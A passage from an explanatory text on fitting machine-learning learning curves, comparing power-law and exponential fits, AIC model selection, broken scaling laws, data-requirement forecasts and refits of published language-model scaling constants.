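The squared terms cancel, which leaves 0.0125 × floor = 0.00125, so the floor is 0.10. The excess errors are then 0.20, 0.15 and 0.1125. Each doubling removes a quarter of the excess, so α is 0.415.

For the exponential, let E be the excess at 1,000 emails and q the factor by which another 1,000 emails shrink it. The first doubling adds 1,000 emails and the second adds 2,000, so

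E · (1 − q) = 0.05 and E · q · (1 − q²) = 0.0375.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives q · (1 + q) = 0.75. The solution is q = 0.5, so the excess halves with every 1,000 emails, E is 0.10 and the floor is 0.20.

| Training emails | Power law, floor 0.10 | Exponential, floor 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2,000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4,000 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| 8,000 | 0.184 | 0.201 |
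| 16,000 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| 64,000 | 0.136 | 0.200 |

Reaching an error of 0.19 would take about 6,800 emails if the power law holds, but would be impossible if the exponential does.

Over a short range of n, a power law with a large exponent α and a high floor looks the same as one with a small exponent and a low floor. Even if the curve is known to be a power law, three points hardly determine it. Changing the last error from 0.2125 to 0.2100 would give a fitted floor of 0.05 and an α of 0.32, while changing it to 0.2150 would give 0.13 and 0.51. Chance alone moves a measured error by that quarter of a percentage point unless the test set has more than about 27,000 emails.

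### Repeated runs and doubled sizes

Repeating the training at each n with different examples shows how much of the scatter is due to chance. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* by dividing their images into separate training sets, for example four sets that each held a quarter of the data. The variance between runs had a constant part, from random differences in training, and a part proportional to 1/n, from the choice of examples. Small training sets therefore need the most repeats, but they also take the least compute to repeat.

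In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026), between 11 and 30 independent replicators trained each learner on each data set at seven sizes, for a total of 11,536 training runs. The study fitted a power law with a floor to each replicator's seven points. Its summary of the exponents leaves out fits with an R² of 0.7 or less, where R² is the share of the variation in the measured errors that the formula accounts for. This removes failed fits, but it would also remove curves that follow another shape, so the remaining fits can't show that power laws are common.

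The training sizes should grow by a constant factor, such as two. Ten equally spaced sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 would put six between 5,000 and 10,000, where a slow curve hardly changes. On a power law, each doubling removes the same fraction of the excess, so each step tests the formula equally.

### Residuals and the cost of an extra constant

A residual is the measured error minus the error the formula gives. If the formula has the right shape, the residuals scatter around zero without a pattern. If they are positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, the real curve bends more than the formula. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for such trends before using a fit to plan a larger run, because they can be a sign that the slope or the floor is changing.

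A high R² can hide these problems. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted 71 curves for nine learners on eight data sets, averaging ten runs for each point. On a weather data set, the average R² was 0.9921 when each learner had its own exponent and 0.9904 when all of them shared one. The difference was below 0.01 on seven of the eight data sets. Either the learners have nearly the same exponent or R² is too insensitive to show how their exponents differ.

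Adding a constant to a formula never makes its best fit worse, so a fair comparison has to charge for it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this. For a least-squares fit with k constants to m measured points,

AIC = 2k + m · ln(RSS/m),

where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. The formula with the lowest value is the preferred one. When there are few points, statisticians add a correction of 2k(k + 1)/(m − k − 1). With seven points, the total charge is then 7 for two constants, 14 for three and 28 for four. A third constant is worth having only if it divides the RSS by at least 2.7, and a fourth only if it divides it by a further 7.4.

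If two formulas have the same number of constants, AIC's penalties for them cancel and only the residuals matter. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compares a power law and an exponential in this way, each with two constants, although it plots them against reasoning depth instead of n. The power law's AIC was lower by at least 13.9 in all five settings, so the measurements were at least about a thousand times more probable under the power law than under the exponential. In the spam example, both formulas have three constants and leave no residuals, so AIC can't separate them.

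The AIC also assumes that the errors at different sizes are independent. They often aren't, because researchers tend to use the same test set throughout and to build each training set by adding to the previous one.

### A power law that gets steeper

In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) used the corrected AIC to choose between four formulas: a power law, a power law with a floor, and two versions of a "broken" power law, which changes smoothly from one exponent to another. They trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven training sets that doubled in size from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, with three random starts for each.

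The simpler broken power law had the lowest AIC for all three networks. Its exponent was between 0.15 and 0.18 for small training sets and between 0.38 and 0.42 for large ones. Each doubling of the training set therefore removed 10% to 12% of the error at first and would eventually remove 23% to 25%. The crossover between the two exponents came at about 27,000 to 52,000 materials. Großmann and colleagues suggest that a network learns only broad trends from small training sets, and that larger ones cover enough kinds of material for it to learn the details.

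The later exponent is less certain than the earlier one, because only two or three of the seven training-set sizes lie above the crossover. For the network with a final exponent of 0.42, the fitted slope is only about 0.35 at 160,000 materials, so the final value is an extrapolation. The bend also depended on the size of the network. With about a million parameters, the curve was an ordinary power law, and the smallest networks began to level off at around 40,000 materials.

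Großmann and colleagues did not include an exponential among the candidates, although an exponential also gets steeper on log-log axes. The AIC formula in their paper has the wrong sign, so it would give worse fits better scores. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the comparison harder to check.

### Predicting errors at larger sizes

The strongest test is to fit each formula to the errors at smaller training sizes and compare its predictions with the errors at larger ones. An unnecessary constant that fits the noise at small n usually makes these predictions worse. Researchers have to make the predictions before looking at the errors at larger sizes, because a formula with three constants can nearly always be adjusted to fit one more point afterwards.

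Hoiem and colleagues ran a version of this test on 16 image classifiers. They trained each one on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class, then left out one size at a time and predicted the classifier's error at that size from the other four. The table shows the prediction errors in percentage points, and its last column is for the forecast at 400 images per class from the smaller sizes.

| Formula | R² | Average prediction error | Prediction error at 400 |
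|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.998 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Same, with α fixed at 0.5 | 0.988 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| α fixed at 0.5, plus a 1/n term | 0.999 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| α fitted, plus a term with exponent 2α | 0.999 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The formula with the most constants had one of the two highest values of R² but predicted worse than the ordinary power law. The weighting of the points mattered about as much as the choice of formula. The better method gave less weight to training-set sizes with noisy results, and it gave no extra weight to sizes with more runs. Weighting every run equally instead raised the error at 400 images from 0.85 to 1.26 points.

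To test how reliable the fitted constants were, Hoiem and colleagues simulated new measurements for one network at four sizes and refitted the curve 100 times. The floor varied widely between fits, but the error at a given size was much more stable, and so was a quantity they call data-reliance. Data-reliance is roughly how much the error would rise if three quarters of the training data were missing, and on a power law it equals 2α times the excess error. In the spam example, the floors of the two curves differ by a factor of two, but the data-reliance at 4,000 emails is 0.093 on the power law and 0.069 on the exponential. Hoiem and colleagues therefore recommend comparing learners by error and data-reliance instead of by floor and exponent. Part of the stability comes from their fitting method, which pulls α slightly towards 0.5.

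A forecast becomes less certain the further it goes beyond the measured range. Zhao and Ren explain that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of that distance, and that estimating the floor adds more uncertainty. A test at twice the largest fitted size is therefore much easier to pass than one at a hundred times that size.

### Small errors in accuracy, large errors in data

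People who collect data often need to know how many examples it would take to reach a target score. This is harder to predict than the score for a given number of examples, because where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the number of examples. On the power law above, misjudging the error rate by one percentage point at 8,000 emails changes the estimate by about 2,300 emails.

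Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, measured this problem on ImageNet. Their network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to results from up to 600,000 images: a power law with a floor, a logarithm, an arctangent and an algebraic root (which, like the arctangent, levels off). The predicted accuracies at 900,000 images were wrong by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of how many images were needed for 67% were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000.

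With only 10% of ImageNet, the forecasts were much worse. The arctangent had by far the lowest typical error in predicting accuracy, 3.2 points compared with 23.9 for the power law, but it was a bad guide to how much data to collect. It would have led the developers to collect about 4.5 million images, five times as many as they needed.

The other three formulas, the power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root, usually underestimated how much data was needed. Mahmood and colleagues suggested collecting the data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. They also aimed slightly above the target performance, by a margin learned from an earlier data set. With both changes, these formulas usually led to collecting between one and two times the necessary amount. The results come from simulations that estimated performance by drawing straight lines between measurements at different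 data set sizes, instead of training a new network after each round.

A year later, *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, by Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, started with much less data, often only one to five images per class. With so little data, the power law could greatly overestimate how much more was needed, in one case by a factor of twelve. On log-log axes, the error falls slowly at first and then along a steeper straight line, so a power law fitted to the early part is too flat. Jain and colleagues used a curve for the early part and a straight line after it. A separate model, trained on learning curves from other data sets, predicted where the straight part begins.

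This lowered the average prediction error from 9.2 to 5.8 points across 16 classification data sets, and by a third across 10 data sets for finding objects in images. In the twelvefold case, it reduced the overestimate to 1.9 times the necessary amount. Limiting the first round of collection to the range where the forecast was still fairly certain reduced it further, to 1.2 times. The arctangent, which had done well for Mahmood and colleagues, had an average error of 9.3 points on the same classification data sets, no better than the power law. How well a formula predicts one part of the curve is therefore a poor guide to how well it will predict another.

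### Can a flexible formula fit anything?

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to any number of bends and to several quantities at once, such as training examples, parameters and training steps. The formula can also describe errors that rise again because of overfitting.

A close fit to known points is no evidence for such a formula, because the formula is so flexible. With one input, a power law with a floor and one adjustable bend has six constants, and each further bend adds three. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough bends, their formula can approximate any continuous positive curve as closely as desired. On logarithmic axes, its core is a small neural network.

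They reply that it also predicts points left out of the fit. They compared it with two simpler formulas and three reduced versions of it. The full formula predicted best on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had released, its typical error was about 0.8%, compared with 6% for the formula in which the value of repeated text decays exponentially.

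The reduced versions can approximate the same curves as the full formula, but they predicted worse on most tasks. Flexibility alone therefore can't explain the full formula's better predictions. Its additional structure, such as separate limits for too little data and too small a model, seems to guide the extrapolation.

This answers the objection only for the range that the held-out points cover. Caballero and colleagues also show that a bend is predictable only if some of the fitted points are close enough to it. They used a task similar to the lamp puzzle, on which a network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps, and averaged more than 100 runs for each point. Even in a noise-free simulation, the fit could not locate a bend that was too far from the fitted points. The formula's success also doesn't show that the underlying curve is a power law, because with enough bends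 the formula could closely match an exponential over any measured range.

### The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues

A mistake in the fitting procedure can survive in a published result, as it did in the best-known fit in the field, the language-model formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and had several reasons to distrust the original constants. The residuals were not centred on zero. The constants also implied that the best model would be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, based on two other methods in their paper.

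Part of the problem was rounding. The fitted exponent was 0.2849, and the paper printed 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the part of the loss due to limited data by 13%, or about 0.04 nats. The rest came from the optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalties for the individual runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit.

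The same fault made the result look far too certain. From their constants, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. To estimate such a range, researchers refit the formula to many random resamples of the runs and see how much the answer varies. Because the optimiser stopped early, the answer hardly changed between resamples. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about 50 times as wide, and calculated that a range as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs instead of a few hundred.

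*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used another method to recover 115 of the runs from a chart and found a range more than 40 times as wide as the original. It also reproduced the narrow range by starting every refit from the values already fitted, a common shortcut. The main conclusion of Hoffmann and colleagues, that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, held in both checks.

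The corrected constants are still sensitive to a few runs. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of the 245 runs, which had very little data for the size of the model. Including them raises the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45 and the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, but the exponent for the best model size stays at 0.51. As in the experiments of Hoiem and colleagues, the data determine some combinations of the constants much more precisely than the individual constants.

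### Near-equal fits

A better optimiser would not remove all of this uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (October 2026) examined how much a formula's extrapolations can differ when two sets of constants fit the measurements almost equally well. On artificial data, they found two power laws whose fitting losses, the total penalties for the gaps between formula and measurements, were within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the measured range, the two laws' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same model loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

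In a least-squares fit to 100 points, a 1% difference in the fitting loss would change the AIC by only about one unit, which is too little to prefer either curve.

They then studied four published collections of language-model runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. The standard procedure starts an optimiser from a grid of about 3,000 initial guesses and keeps the best result. That result's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the true minimum. More initial guesses did not always help, and on one collection 32 gave a better fit than 3,125.

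For each collection, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as the standard result. The computing power needed to reach a target loss differed between the resulting curves by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the optimiser did not find the minimum, and the rest because the data do not determine the curve. The search could have missed more extreme curves, so the true spread may be larger.

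To find the true minimum, they rewrote the formula so that raising any constant can only raise its predictions for the measured runs. If each constant lies within a known range, setting them all to their lowest values and then to their highest gives the lower and upper limits of the predictions. A computer can therefore discard a block of possible constants if even the best fit within those limits is worse than a curve it has already found. It then divides the remaining blocks into smaller ones and repeats the process. Calculating each limit of the forecast at a given size took less than a minute for a curve with three constants, but exact limits for five constants still required too much computation.

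These ranges do not show how probable each curve is, so they are not confidence intervals. Each point also came from a single training run, and the analysis does not account for variation between runs. All the curves are power laws with a floor, so allowing other shapes would widen the ranges further. The forecasts concern computing power instead of n, but they involve the same floor and exponents.

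### What would count against each shape

If each training set is twice as large as the last, the gain from each doubling can be used to check the curve's shape without estimating the floor. A gain is the difference between two errors, so the floor cancels out.

| Shape | Each gain compared with the one before | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | Twice as large | Later examples add less than earlier ones |
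| Log-linear growth | Equally large | Gains per doubling steadily shrink or grow |
| Power law with a floor | A constant fraction, 2^(−α) | The fraction itself steadily rises or falls |
| Saturating exponential with a floor | A multiple that falls from nearly 2 towards 0 | Gains continue after the curve should be flat |

In the spam example, the second gain is 75% of the first on both curves. The third gain is again 75% of the second on the power law, but only 31% on the exponential. Gains are noisier than the errors, so this check needs large test sets and repeated runs.

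A single measurement at a much larger training size can be enough to reject the exponential. At 16,000 training emails, the exponential predicts an error of 0.200 and the power law predicts 0.163. With 1,000 test emails, this difference is about three times what chance would typically cause. An error near 0.163 would rule out the exponential with a floor of 0.20, but not a stretched exponential or a sum of several exponentials. The comparison by Barkeshli and colleagues did not rule these out either.

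An error near 0.200 at both 16,000 and 64,000 emails would be strong evidence against the power law. But a curve that follows a power law up to the largest measured n may depart from it just beyond that point, as it does for a help desk with a long but finite list of questions.
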